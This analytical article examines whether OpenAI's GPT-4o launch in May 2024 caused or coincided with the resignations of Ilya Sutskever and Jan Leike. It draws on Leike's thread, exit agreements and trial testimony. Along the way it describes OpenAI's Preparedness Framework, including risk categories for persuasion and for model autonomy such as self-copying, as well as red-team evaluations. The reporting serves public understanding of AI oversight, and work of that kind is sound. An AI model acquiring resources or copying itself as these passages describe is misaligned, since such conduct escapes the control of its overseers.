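# The GPT-4o launch and the May 2024 safety resignations at OpenAI

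## Background: the launch, the team and the claim

On 13 May 2024 OpenAI, the San Francisco company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, presented GPT-4o, an AI model that could hold a spoken conversation with almost no delay. The next day Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the company's research on controlling future AI systems, resigned. On 17 May Leike wrote on the social network X that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety* (Goldman and Kahn, 2024) covered the post that day, along with Bloomberg's report that OpenAI had dissolved Sutskever and Leike's team.

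The launch and the resignations fit easily into one story, in which OpenAI rushed out a talking assistant and the people in charge of safety left in protest. Judging that story requires some knowledge of the company, especially of who did which kind of safety work there.

### OpenAI in the spring of 2024

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a nonprofit. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, or AGI (roughly, AI that matches or outdoes people at most kinds of work), benefits all of humanity. In 2019 the nonprofit created a for-profit subsidiary to pay for larger models and kept control of it, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. In May 2024, then, a charity's board had the last word over a company that sold chatbot subscriptions. (The for-profit became a public benefit corporation in October 2025, still under the nonprofit's control.)

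OpenAI's revenue was growing very fast. In June 2024 the chief executive told staff that annualized revenue had reached $3.4 billion, more than double the figure of about six months earlier, according to *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Doubles to $3.4 Billion Since Late 2023* by Palazzolo, Woo and Efrati. The Decoder's *OpenAI revenue doubles to $3.4 billion in six months, report says* reported that an OpenAI spokesperson called the numbers "inaccurate" without giving details, but they were probably close. A New York Times article of 27 September 2024, quoted in Willison (2024), drew on OpenAI's financial documents and put August revenue at $300 million, an annual rate of $3.6 billion. The company expected ChatGPT alone to bring in $2.7 billion in 2024, up from $700 million the year before.

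Sam Altman was the chief executive. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, led research, product and safety, according to a board statement (OpenAI, 2023), so the same executive oversaw launches and safety work. Sutskever was a co-founder and the chief scientist. Leike was head of alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what people intend.

### GPT-4o

Users could already talk to ChatGPT before May 2024, but the replies were slow. One model turned speech into text, a second (GPT-3.5 or GPT-4) wrote a reply, and a third read the reply aloud. The wait averaged 2.8 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 5.4 seconds with GPT-4. The second model took in and produced only text, so it could not pick up a speaker's tone, tell two speakers apart, laugh or sing. GPT-4o (the "o" is for "omni") replaced the chain with one neural network that OpenAI had trained on text, images and sound together.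 It answered speech in 320 milliseconds on average, about as fast as a person in conversation, according to OpenAI's *Hello GPT‑4o* (2024).

The new model only matched GPT-4 Turbo, OpenAI's previous best model, on written English and code, but it ran twice as fast and cost developers half as much. It improved speed, price and voice more than reasoning. A model that writes no better than the last one gives less reason to fear new dangerous skills, but OpenAI acknowledged that the audio features carried "novel risks". On 13 May the company released only text and image input with text output, and promised the new voice feature to paying users in the coming weeks.

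OpenAI had a commercial reason to show something that week. GPT-4 was more than a year old, and Anthropic, Cohere and Google had all released models that they said matched or beat it on some benchmarks. Google's annual developer conference began the next day. In *OpenAI debuts a speedier model for powering ChatGPT and more free features*, a Bloomberg report from the day of the launch, Metz and Ghaffary (2024) described OpenAI as working to keep its lead. The update gave free users several features previously limited to subscribers.

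### Two safety teams, often taken for one

In July 2023, OpenAI announced the Superalignment team, led by Sutskever and Leike, to work on AI systems much smarter than people, which did not yet exist. Developers usually make a chatbot behave by having people judge its answers and training the model towards the ones they prefer. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, this stops working once people can no longer reliably supervise the system. The team planned to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a human, then use large amounts of computing power to set it to work on the problem. It also planned to train misaligned models on purpose to check that its methods could catch them. OpenAI promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, spread over four years. The announcement described this as an addition to existing work on the safety of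 current models such as ChatGPT.

OpenAI formed the Preparedness team three months later, under Aleksander Madry. According to OpenAI's *Frontier risk and preparedness*, the team would use evaluations and internal red teaming (attempts by employees to make a model misbehave) to find out what the newest models could do in the wrong hands. In a document for the UK AI Safety Summit that autumn, OpenAI described Superalignment as working on the control of superintelligence and Preparedness as working on the misuse of increasingly capable models. Another safety team dealt with products already on sale. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023), the clearest account of this division, places Madry's group between the other two in time because it examined the most powerful models while OpenAI was developing and releasing them. The group then had four people,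 and Madry hoped for 15 to 20.

Sutskever and Leike did not run the team that tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks. If OpenAI cut those tests short, the pressure fell first on Madry's Preparedness team. Sutskever and Leike's team, Superalignment, was not entirely separate from that work, since OpenAI's written procedure listed it among the groups Preparedness should consult about safeguards and ratings. Still, anyone who attributes the resignations to the GPT-4o tests has to show how they were connected, and much commentary skips that step by referring to "the safety team" as if OpenAI had only one.

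The confusion continued in coverage of the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. The Mendocino Voice (2026) described the testimony of Rosie Campbell, a former employee who had worked in yet another group, AGI Readiness. In its account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that AGI Readiness would close and that Superalignment "would also be disbanded", though Superalignment had already been disbanded half a year earlier.

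### How OpenAI rated a model before release

The written procedure was OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which the company published on 18 December 2023. It covers catastrophic risk only, meaning harm on the scale of hundreds of billions of dollars or severe injury or death for many people. It has four categories:

- cybersecurity;
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
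- persuasion;
- model autonomy, such as a model's ability to acquire resources or copy itself without help.

The Preparedness team rates the model's risk in each category twice, as low, medium, high or critical. The first rating is for the model without safeguards, after testers have used special prompts and extra training to bring out the worst it can do. The second is for the model with safeguards, and OpenAI uses this rating to decide about release. A model's overall rating is its highest rating in any category. Persuasion was the category that mattered most for GPT-4o.

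| Rating | Meaning in the persuasion category | Consequence if the rating holds after safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Low | As persuasive as a low-quality article | OpenAI may release the model |
| Medium | As persuasive as typical human writing, such as an opinion piece in a reputable newspaper | OpenAI may release the model |
| High | As persuasive as someone able to change opinion across a whole country | No release; development may go on |
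| Critical | Able to talk almost anyone into acting against their own interest | No release, and no further development except to make the model safer |

The team reports its results to the Safety Advisory Group, an internal body whose members are appointed by OpenAI's leadership. The group's chair passes each case to the leadership with a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the decision, which the board may reverse. The advisory group has no veto, and the framework allows the leadership to decide without the group.

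OpenAI rated GPT-4o medium risk overall, which permitted release under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI admitted that the framework's thresholds were "speculative". The framework called for evaluations before, during and after training but set no minimum time for them, so a very short round of tests could technically comply. The blogger thezvi, in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the document as better than expected when it came out, but found it vague in several places and thought it would work only if the company honored its spirit. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* is a later version than the one that applied to GPT-4o.

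These ratings also don't cover some of the most obvious worries about a talking assistant, such as imitating a real person's voice or identifying a speaker. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024), the public report on the model's safety tests, treats these risks in a separate section, with their own tests and safeguards. A model could do badly on those tests and still pass the test for catastrophic risk.

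### The board crisis of November 2023

On 17 November 2023 the board, which included Sutskever, fired Altman for not being "consistently candid" with it and made Murati interim chief executive. Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave. Sutskever, who had helped organise the firing, said he regretted his part in it and signed the staff letter calling for Altman's return. Altman returned as chief executive five days after the firing, under a largely new board that did not include Sutskever.

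People still disagree over how far that fight was about safety. In March 2024 OpenAI published a summary of a review by the law firm WilmerHale, which attributed the firing to a loss of trust between Altman and the board rather than to worries about product safety or the pace of development. The new board had commissioned the review and the public saw only the summary, but testimony at the 2026 trial partly supports its finding. Ortutay and O'Brien's *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, one of the directors who fired Altman, said there was "no one single cause" and described a pattern involving honesty and resistance to oversight. Sutskever testified that he had thought about removing Altman for at least a year beforehand, and he had compiled a 52-page document for the board. But trust and safety are hard to separate here.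 According to Reuters' *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026), Sutskever also told the court that Altman's conduct did not serve "any grand goal", including the creation of safe AGI.

### Three readings of "safety versus products"

Leike's phrase has shaped how people understand the resignations ever since. By August 2024 the same criticism had reached Congress, where Senator Warren and Representative Trahan (2024) wrote to Altman that board members and employees had repeatedly warned that OpenAI "has sacrificed safety in the pursuit of profit". Two years later, Campbell testified that the company had become less focused on research and more on commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice. These claims are about OpenAI in general. The claim that GPT-4o had something to do with two particular resignations is much narrower, and evidence for the general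 claims does not automatically support it. There are at least three positions on whether and how the launch and the departures were connected.

According to the trigger reading, the launch caused the resignations or set their date. If so, the people who left should mention the launch or its tests when they explain why. There should also be evidence from before they decided to go, such as an objection by Sutskever or Leike to releasing this model, or a dispute over how long to test it. Their silence would be only weak evidence against the trigger reading, because OpenAI's exit terms at the time put departing employees' equity at risk if they refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company. The launch could also have affected only the date, for instance if someone held back the news of a departure until the presentation was over, but that would be a publicity decision and little evidence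 about safety.

On the shared-cause reading, the same company priorities led to both the launch and the resignations, and neither event caused the other. The people who resigned might then never mention GPT-4o and would instead describe a long disagreement. Signs of it should appear in how OpenAI divided its resources, especially in computing power or staff that it promised to safety research but gave to products. The people who tested GPT-4o should report similar pressure even though they worked on a different team, and other launches should show it too. This reading is too easy to confirm, because OpenAI always had a product on the way and obviously cared about selling it. Stronger evidence would be a case in which a product deadline conflicted with a safety commitment and someone chose the deadline.

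If the timing was a coincidence, Sutskever and Leike had other reasons to leave and would have left that spring whatever OpenAI was launching. Those reasons would probably predate GPT-4o and be separate from product policy, and the obvious candidate is Sutskever's break with Altman in November 2023. Evidence that either man had decided to leave before the launch date was set would support this explanation, as would evidence that the GPT-4o tests were unremarkable by OpenAI's standards. If the company presented something large every few weeks, a resignation on a random day would also often fall close to a launch.

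Sutskever and Leike may have left for different reasons. Sutskever's farewell expressed confidence that OpenAI would build AGI that is "both safe and beneficial", while Leike's post three days later was an accusation. The trigger and shared-cause readings could also both be true of one person, if the launch brought a long quarrel over priorities to a head.

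## The launch and the resignations, day by day

The case for a connection begins with the timing, since the resignations came one day after the launch. Readers can easily read too much into that, partly because the public doesn't know when the two men decided to leave, only when they announced it.

### 10 to 28 May 2024

On Friday 10 May OpenAI tried to calm rumours about an event it had planned for the following Monday. An unidentified chatbot that seemed about as good as GPT-4 had appeared on a benchmarking website, and Altman had been hinting about it on X. The company said it would not present GPT-5 or a search engine. Google's share price rose on the news, according to Metz and Ghaffary.

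Murati, not Altman, led the livestream on Monday 13 May. The audio kept cutting out during the demonstration. GPT-4o coached a researcher through an algebra problem, then complimented his outfit in a flirtatious voice.

On Tuesday 14 May, the day Google's I/O conference opened, OpenAI announced that Sutskever was leaving. In a message to staff, published by OpenAI (2024), Altman called the parting "very sad" and named Jakub Pachocki, until then the director of research, as the new chief scientist. Sutskever posted a friendly farewell on X and said his next project meant a lot to him personally. Leike announced his own departure hours later, as Semafor reported. His post that Tuesday, quoted in *OpenAI's leadership shakeup continues* (Hetzner, 2024), read in full, "I resigned."

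Leike stayed for two more days, until 16 May. In his "shiny products" thread on Friday 17 May, he wrote that the previous day had been his last. Bloomberg reported the break-up of the Superalignment team, also on 17 May.

On 19 May OpenAI paused Sky, the voice it had used in the demonstration, because it sounded like Scarlett Johansson's. On 23 May, in *OpenAI’s week of chaos has reopened a festering wound*, Goldman (2024) contrasted the mood with the staff's unity behind Altman six months earlier.

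On 28 May OpenAI (2024) announced that its board had formed a Safety and Security Committee. Its members were four directors, including Altman and the chair, Bret Taylor, and five senior employees, including Pachocki and Madry, the head of Preparedness. The directors led the committee, whose first task was to review OpenAI's safety processes over 90 days and make recommendations to the board. In the same post, OpenAI disclosed that it had "recently begun training its next frontier model". It did not mention the resignations, although PBS cited them as background in its report on the committee. The committee may well have been a response to Leike's criticism, but OpenAI would have wanted something to say about safety anyway when it announced that it had started training a more powerful model.

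### What OpenAI launched, and what it hoped to gain

Before the launch, people without a subscription were limited to the older GPT-3.5 (MacRumors, 2024). OpenAI now began giving them GPT-4o, along with web search, data analysis, file uploads, memory and the GPT Store, a catalogue of chatbots made by other users. Willison (2024) noted on launch day that OpenAI had never before made its best model directly available to people who did not pay.

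After a certain number of GPT-4o messages, ChatGPT switched free users back to GPT-3.5. ChatGPT Plus subscribers could send up to five times as many messages. They also got the new Mac desktop app first, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑4o and more tools to ChatGPT free users*. A Windows app was to follow later in the year.

The lower price was the attraction for developers who built products on OpenAI's models. VentureBeat reported that they would pay $5 for every million tokens (word fragments) they sent to the model and $15 for every million it generated. OpenAI would release the new voice and video functions to a small group of partners first.

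OpenAI could give away its best model partly because GPT-4o was cheaper to run, and it presented the wider access as the first result of two years' work on efficiency. More than 100 million people already used ChatGPT every week. A better free version would attract more, and some of those who reached the message limit would subscribe. In *GPT-4o*, a blog post published on launch day, Altman said he was proud that the model was free and had no ads, but added, "We are a business and will find plenty of things to charge for".

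OpenAI also had to impress investors. Earlier that month Altman had said he was prepared to burn billions of dollars a year in pursuit of AGI, but that the company had to keep securing the money. Hetzner took this to mean that OpenAI had to keep delivering results ahead of rivals like Google. A deal with Apple may have been at stake too. The two companies were reportedly in talks at the time, and in June Apple announced it would build ChatGPT into its devices.

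The state of the voice feature is more revealing than any of these motives. It was the centrepiece of the presentation, but OpenAI started releasing it only in late July. The company held the event on 13 May without waiting for the whole product to be finished.

### Why 13 May

The best-sourced explanation is that OpenAI wanted to present before Google. In March, Google had announced the date of its conference. *Before Mira Murati's surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) reports that OpenAI knew Google would show a range of new AI features there and preview a model with abilities similar to GPT-4o's. OpenAI scheduled its own presentation for the day before to draw attention away from Google and avoid the impression that Google was pulling ahead. When safety staff asked for more time, Murati reportedly told them the date could not move, although she had sometimes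 delayed earlier launches for them.

All of this comes from people who spoke anonymously. OpenAI rejected the account and said only its safety and readiness processes determine when it releases a model.

Comments from OpenAI's own side give the anonymous version some support. In a July 2024 Washington Post article, reprinted by the Sun Journal, a representative of the Preparedness team defended the tests. This person had realised that time would be short and had spoken to Murati and other leaders about it in April. They agreed that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. Bad results would therefore have changed the model but not the launch date. The two accounts can partly be reconciled, because OpenAI could still have used the safety process to decide which version to release while choosing the date around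 Google's calendar. But OpenAI's claim that nothing besides the safety process affected the timing is hard to believe.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, allege in a lawsuit that Altman moved the release forward to 13 May to come out a day before Google, as PPC Land reported. A December 2025 suit over a murder-suicide in Connecticut also alleges that OpenAI wanted to beat Google by one day, according to Fortune (2025). These are plaintiffs' claims and may draw on the earlier press reports, so they add little independent confirmation. "Moved forward" is also a stronger claim than "scheduled", because it implies that OpenAI gave up a later planned date. If that happened, it was probably no later than April, when the Preparedness team already knew it would be short of time.

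The Raine family's lawyers make the most direct claim that the launch triggered a resignation. In Tech Justice Law Project's *From Homework Help to Suicide Planning* (2025), a press release about the suit, they say they expect to submit evidence that OpenAI's safety team objected to the release and that Sutskever "quit over it". That is a statement of what the lawyers hope to prove, not evidence. About five weeks later, Sutskever gave a different reason under oath in Musk's case against OpenAI. He had "a big new vision" that suited a new company better, as CTech's *Ilya Sutskever breaks silence on OpenAI departure* reported.

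### How much the closeness can prove

If the departures had nothing to do with any launch and could have fallen on any day of the year, it would be unusual but not extraordinary for them to fall next to one by chance. If OpenAI had six major launches in a leap year, 42 of the 366 days would fall within three days of a launch (seven days for each), or about 11%. Eighteen days, or about 5%, would fall within one day of a launch.

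Six is close to the real number. In the twelve months up to and including 13 May 2024, OpenAI presented:

- ChatGPT Enterprise, a version for companies (28 August);
- the image generator DALL-E 3 (20 September);
- voice conversations and image input for ChatGPT (25 September);
- GPT-4 Turbo and custom chatbots (6 November);
- the GPT Store (10 January);
- a preview of the video generator Sora (15 February);
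- GPT-4o (13 May).

That makes seven, but the count depends on what qualifies as "major". Counting only new flagship language models gives two, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o. A broader count might add the iPhone app, the Android app, the data-analysis tool Code Interpreter, ChatGPT's memory and the preview of Voice Engine, a tool for copying voices, for a total of twelve.

| Launches counted | Chance of falling on the day after a launch | Within one day either side | Within three days either side |
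|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (flagship language models only) | 0.5% | 2% | 4% |
| 6 (the worked example) | 2% | 5% | 11% |
| 7 (the list above) | 2% | 6% | 13% |
| 12 (the generous list) | 3% | 10% | 23% |

The answer ranges from one in 200 to almost one in four, though the highest figures are slightly too high because some launches came within days of each other. Companies rarely announce anything at weekends, and counting only working days also raises the 5% in the worked example to 7%. Leike's thread came four days after the launch, outside even the three-day window, and a window wide enough to include it raises the 11% to 15%. The smallest numbers are the least trustworthy, because people noticed how close the events were first and could pick the window afterwards.

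The 5% figure is the chance of such close dates if the launch didn't cause the departures, not the chance that the timing was a coincidence. Comparing the two explanations also requires an estimate of how likely such close dates would be if the launch did cause them. Suppose that someone who resigns over a launch announces it within a day of the launch half the time, and otherwise leaves during the tests or some weeks later. The dates would then be ten times as likely if the launch caused the departures as if the timing was a coincidence, which would be substantial evidence that it caused them. But this assumes that an unrelated departure could have been announced on any day. If OpenAI or the person leaving held the news back until the launch was over, an unrelated departure might also be announced within a day of it half the time. The dates would then be equally likely under both explanations,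 and so wouldn't be evidence for either.

Sutskever and Leike led the same team and announced their exits within hours of each other, so the dates were almost certainly connected. Multiplying 5% by 5% to get a chance of one in 400 would treat the resignations as independent and overstate how unlikely their timing was.

Hetzner listed three other people who had worked on safety and left OpenAI earlier that year: William Saunders, Daniel Kokotajlo, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, whom OpenAI had reportedly fired for leaking information. Counting Sutskever's and Leike's resignations as one departure, that makes four. If the dates were random, the chance that at least one would fall within a day of one of six launches is about 18%. Saunders, for instance, resigned in February, the month of the Sora preview. But losing a team's two leaders is a bigger event than losing one member, and observers would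 have paid less attention if a launch had coincided with a single member's departure.

### Did someone wait for the launch to pass?

A person who resigns may decide to leave, tell the employer, announce it publicly and stop working on different dates. The only firm dates here are those of Sutskever's public announcement and of Leike's announcement and last day. The two announcements came close to the launch, but the claim that the launch triggered the resignations is mainly about the decisions to leave.

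Sutskever probably decided to leave well before the launch. According to Kahn and colleagues and the Washington Post article, he had not returned to work at OpenAI since Altman's reinstatement in November 2023. His exit ended "months of speculation" about his future, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI chief scientist is leaving the company* (2024). He kept his title, and OpenAI's credits for GPT-4o include his name, so he may have done some work remotely. But the launch in May seems unlikely to have caused a break that was already visible in November.

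The announcement looks prepared. On the day it came out, Altman already had a successor to name and knew that Sutskever had his own project in mind. OpenAI probably didn't arrange all that in the roughly 24 hours after the livestream, though it could have done so in a week. Sutskever's testimony doesn't date the resignation any more precisely. When a lawyer asked him in October 2025 whether he had resigned in May 2024, he answered that he did not remember, but that it sounded "within the range".

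The most likely explanation for the timing is that OpenAI held the news until the presentation was over. The company's leaders had known roughly when the launch would be since at least April, and they would not have wanted to introduce a new product on the day the chief scientist left. Sutskever may also have preferred to wait, since his farewell was warm and he still owned a stake in the company. But this is a guess. The Washington Post article noted that OpenAI announced the resignation only after the launch, but did not report that anyone had delayed it.

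Some online commentators suggested instead that a six-month notice period had run out. This does not fit the dates well. Sutskever voted to fire Altman on 17 November and is unlikely to have given notice before then, so six months' notice would have ended on 17 May at the earliest. The explanation works only if OpenAI announced his departure a few days before it took effect.

Even less is known about why Leike left when he did. His announcement, "I resigned," is in the past tense, so he may have told the company days or weeks earlier. His last day came two days after the announcement, which is short for the head of a team and fits either earlier notice or a sudden decision. If he was waiting for something, it may have been for Sutskever to leave, in which case the launch affected Leike's date only by affecting Sutskever's. But there are no reports that Leike had been away from OpenAI that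 spring, so a late quarrel over GPT-4o is much more plausible for him than for Sutskever.

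## What the people who left said about their reasons

Leike's thread of 17 May is the most direct evidence about motive from that week. In it he makes several complaints covering different periods, which readers can easily miss if they see only the line about "shiny products".

### Leike's thread, claim by claim

Leike wrote that he had joined OpenAI because he thought it would be the best place in the world to do his research. But he had disagreed with its leaders about the company's core priorities "for quite some time", until they reached "a breaking point", as Goldman and Kahn quoted him that day. The disagreement is very unlikely to have begun with GPT-4o, because the earliest known discussion of its tests took place in April, and a month is hardly "quite some time".

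Leike's phrase "breaking point" gives more support to the reading that the launch was a trigger, because it suggests that something happened late. Leike didn't say what that was, and it could have been the launch, a refused request for computing power, Sutskever's exit, or the last of many small defeats.

He thought OpenAI should put much more of its effort into preparing for the next generations of models, and he listed the work he had in mind. Windows Central's *A former OpenAI employee left after claiming it felt like the 'Titanic'* repeats much of the list, including security, monitoring, preparedness and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to people who try to trick it). GPT-4o is an odd example of what he feared, because it wrote about as well as the model before it. "Preparedness" was also the name of the team that tested GPT-4o, so he may have had those tests in mind, but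 he could just as well have meant being ready in general.

Leike also complained about resources, writing that for the past few months his team had been "sailing against the wind" and had sometimes struggled to get computing power. This is his most concrete claim, and the problem it describes began most recently. GPT-4o could have contributed, since training a new model and preparing to offer it to 100 million people takes a lot of chips, but Leike didn't blame any particular project for the shortage.

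Leike then wrote the famous line that "over the past years, safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny ..." He had worked at OpenAI for about three years, so he was describing a decline that began well before GPT-4o and probably before the Superalignment team existed. Without its first four words, the line sounds like a comment on the talking assistant that OpenAI had presented on Monday. The word "processes" comes closest to mentioning the GPT-4o tests. Leike may well have known that those tests were rushed, since the Preparedness team was supposed to consult his team, but he may equally have been thinking of releases in 2023.

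He ended by telling OpenAI's employees to "learn to feel the AGI" and saying he believed they could "ship" the cultural change the company needed. He didn't ask them to withdraw GPT-4o or delay its voice feature, though the feature wasn't out yet and a public objection might have slowed its release. Someone who had just resigned over the model would probably have asked for something like that.

Leike didn't name GPT-4o anywhere in the thread. Fear of criticising OpenAI can't explain the omission, because he was already criticising the company publicly. Confidentiality might explain part of it. The public didn't learn until July that OpenAI had squeezed the tests into a week, and Leike could not have described that schedule without revealing internal information. But he could have named GPT-4o, which was already public.

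Leike's thread did not mention GPT-4o, which is only moderate evidence against the view that the launch triggered his resignation. Suppose there was a 50% chance that he would have mentioned GPT-4o if he had resigned mainly over it, and almost no chance if he had resigned for other reasons. The omission then cuts the odds that the launch was the trigger by about half. The 50% is a guess, and it should be lower if Leike was being very careful about confidentiality.

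Leike's thread gives much better support to the view that the launch and the resignations had a shared cause. He described a long conflict between products and safety work, and GPT-4o was the product OpenAI was launching at the time. But the thread is only his account, and he was on the losing side of the dispute. A research leader who doesn't get the computing power he wants will often think his company has its priorities wrong, and sometimes the company has good reasons for its decision.

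### Sutskever's farewell

Sutskever made no complaint in his post of 14 May, which Shacknews printed in *OpenAI Chief Scientist Ilya Sutskever is leaving the AI company*. He called OpenAI's trajectory "nothing short of miraculous" and said he was confident it would build safe AGI under leaders including Altman, Murati and the company's president, Greg Brockman.

At face value, Sutskever's endorsement of Altman, the chief executive, and Murati, who reportedly refused to move the launch date, is strong evidence that he did not leave over safety. But his later testimony makes the endorsement hard to believe. In the document he compiled for the board in 2023, he accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", Reuters reported, and he told the court that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time".

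Sutskever was probably being polite in his farewell, since executives' farewells are nearly always warm and he had recently lost a very public fight. He could also have changed his mind between November and May, or trusted OpenAI's researchers while distrusting Altman.

In June 2024, Sutskever and his partners founded Safe Superintelligence, promising to release no product before a safe superintelligence and to shield the work from short-term commercial pressure. Those promises sound like a reaction to how OpenAI worked, but they are also a good way for a new company to recruit researchers, and we can't learn anything from them about GPT-4o in particular.

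### How far the exit agreements limited criticism

Sutskever, like everyone else who left OpenAI at the time, also had a financial reason to be polite. Piper (2024) published the terms of the company's exit agreement in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t* on the day of Leike's thread. The agreement forbade former employees from ever criticising OpenAI or acknowledging that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign, or signed and then broke the terms, could lose their vested equity (shares they had already earned), which was worth millions of dollars for many employees.

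An OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. People close to the company said this was a change of policy as they understood it. When Piper asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

In a post on 18 May, Altman admitted that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said that OpenAI had never used it and that he hadn't known about it (quoted in *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). A follow-up by Vox made it harder to believe that he hadn't known. According to the passage Hasnain quotes, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019 and that the team had noticed it about a month earlier. But Vox had obtained company documents with Altman's and Kwon's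 signatures. A separation letter signed by Kwon plainly stated that departing employees had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units. Todor Markov, a former researcher who had since moved to Anthropic, a competitor, later accused Altman in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew (Fortune, 2025).

The sums could be enormous. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion in May 2026, when OpenAI was valued at roughly $850 billion. If he held the same share in May 2024, when the company was valued at about $80 billion, he had some $650 million to lose, and probably more, because new investors have since diluted the older shareholders. His praise of OpenAI in May 2024 is therefore very weak evidence of his opinion, since he might have written the same post even if he despaired of the company.

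Former employees disagree about how tightly the terms bound them. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a post from around the end of May 2024, estimates that more than 500 people may have signed, of whom only five had by then publicly reported being released. It also warns that signatories faced unlimited personal liability. In the comments, a former employee who had moved to METR, which evaluates AI models, said they had signed the agreement but assumed it didn't cover reasonable factual criticism, and couldn't remember ever worrying about a financial penalty. They saw bigger obstacles to speaking out in ordinary confidentiality, which covers anything an employee sees inside the company, and in the informal ways AI companies can make life difficult for their critics.

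OpenAI soon promised to stop enforcing the ban on criticism and wrote to former employees to release them from it. The releases were patchy, and one recipient hesitated to mention the email in public because the original agreement still forbade any mention of itself. Even people fully released from the ban still had to keep internal information confidential, including the schedule of a safety test. The scarcity of first-hand complaints about GPT-4o is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if people could speak freely.

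These terms do, however, make criticism more credible. Leike posted his thread the day before Altman publicly disowned the equity provision, so whatever he had or hadn't signed, he had reason to think he was putting money at risk. That makes it more likely that he meant what he wrote, though he could still have been wrong about OpenAI.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on OpenAI's governance team, risked more than almost anyone to stay free to criticise the company. He refused to sign an agreement that would have limited that freedom, and expected to give up his equity, about 85% of his family's net worth. He said he quit because he had lost confidence that OpenAI "would behave responsibly around the time of AGI", and he did not mention GPT-4o in his explanation. He had left by 18 April, almost a month before the model's launch. In June he accused the company of "recklessly racing" to be the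 first to build AGI, according to Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

### William Saunders

Saunders worked on the Superalignment team for part of his three years at OpenAI and resigned on 15 February 2024. At first he answered "no comment" when people asked why, but he voiced complaints in interviews that summer.

In a podcast in July, Saunders said he had asked himself whether OpenAI was more like the Apollo space programme or the Titanic. Apollo had serious accidents, but its engineers had built in enough redundancy to bring the crew of Apollo 13 home. The builders of the Titanic thought their ship was unsinkable and didn't provide enough lifeboats. OpenAI wanted to change the world, Saunders said, "and yet when they release things, their priorities are more like a product company", according to Windows Central. One safeguard he wanted was a delay before new models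 came out, so that researchers had time to look for dangers.

Saunders made the remark that bears most directly on GPT-4o, in a Washington Post article reprinted by the Sun Journal. He said he had noticed a pattern of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done "in service of meeting the shipping date" for a new product. The article placed this beside its revelations about the GPT-4o tests, but Saunders was describing earlier work, on a product the article doesn't name. He had left about two months before the April discussions about how to fit the GPT-4o tests in.

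His account is therefore no evidence for the trigger reading, but it is rather good evidence for the shared-cause reading. He described the same kind of pressure from his own time at the company, before anyone was worried about a launch in May. If he had talked about GPT-4o, he would have been repeating what former colleagues told him. However, he gave the interview after Leike's thread and the press coverage had made "products over safety" the standard complaint about OpenAI, which may have shaped how he remembered and described his own experience.

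Saunders gave a fuller account to a US Senate subcommittee that September in *Written Testimony of William Saunders* (2024). He said OpenAI had "repeatedly prioritized deployment over rigor". He also said that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models, including GPT-4. He resigned because he had lost faith that AI companies would make responsible decisions about AGI on their own.

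Saunders also told the senators that the Superalignment team's leaders and many of its key researchers resigned "after struggling to get the resources they needed to be successful". He had been on the team himself, and his testimony supports Leike's account. But he had left three months before Leike and Sutskever, so his knowledge of their final weeks probably came from Leike's thread or from conversations with friends. He included Sutskever among the leaders who left over resources, though Sutskever had not given that reason in public.

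Saunders didn't mention GPT-4o in his testimony. The models he mentioned were GPT-4 and o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI had announced a few days earlier. He called o1 the first system to show steps towards a biological weapons risk, which implies that he didn't think GPT-4o had reached that level. He worried that the company would get used to hurried testing and then miss something in a more dangerous model.

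### Sworn evidence from Musk v. OpenAI

Several of these people, or people close to them, testified under oath in April and May 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit. Musk, who helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, accused Altman and Brockman of enriching themselves by betraying its charitable mission. Safety came up because it was part of that mission, but the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, limited its role in the trial. She told the parties, "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to Fortune (2026).

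Sutskever testified for about an hour on 11 May. WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster* reports that he called the Superalignment team's work the most important at OpenAI "for the long term". In the published accounts, he didn't say that the team had been short of resources or that he had left for that reason. His testimony is still consistent with Leike's complaint, since a leader who thought the team so important would have resented a shortage.

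Sutskever's objection to Altman was about honesty, particularly about executives not getting correct information. He also thought the other directors were inexperienced, had rushed the firing and had taken poor legal advice. Fortune (2026) reported that he backed Altman's return a few days after the firing to try to save the company from destruction. So his signature on the November 2023 staff letter doesn't show that he trusted Altman again, and the warm words in his farewell post probably don't either.

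Sutskever was surprisingly relaxed about OpenAI's commercial side. According to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026), he testified that there had been a consensus to become a for-profit because donations could never pay for a computer as big as the human brain. "If there's no funding, there is no big computer," he told the judge. He also said that OpenAI's mission "is larger than the structure". This testimony suggests that he didn't leave because OpenAI had started selling products, though he could still have objected to rushed launches.

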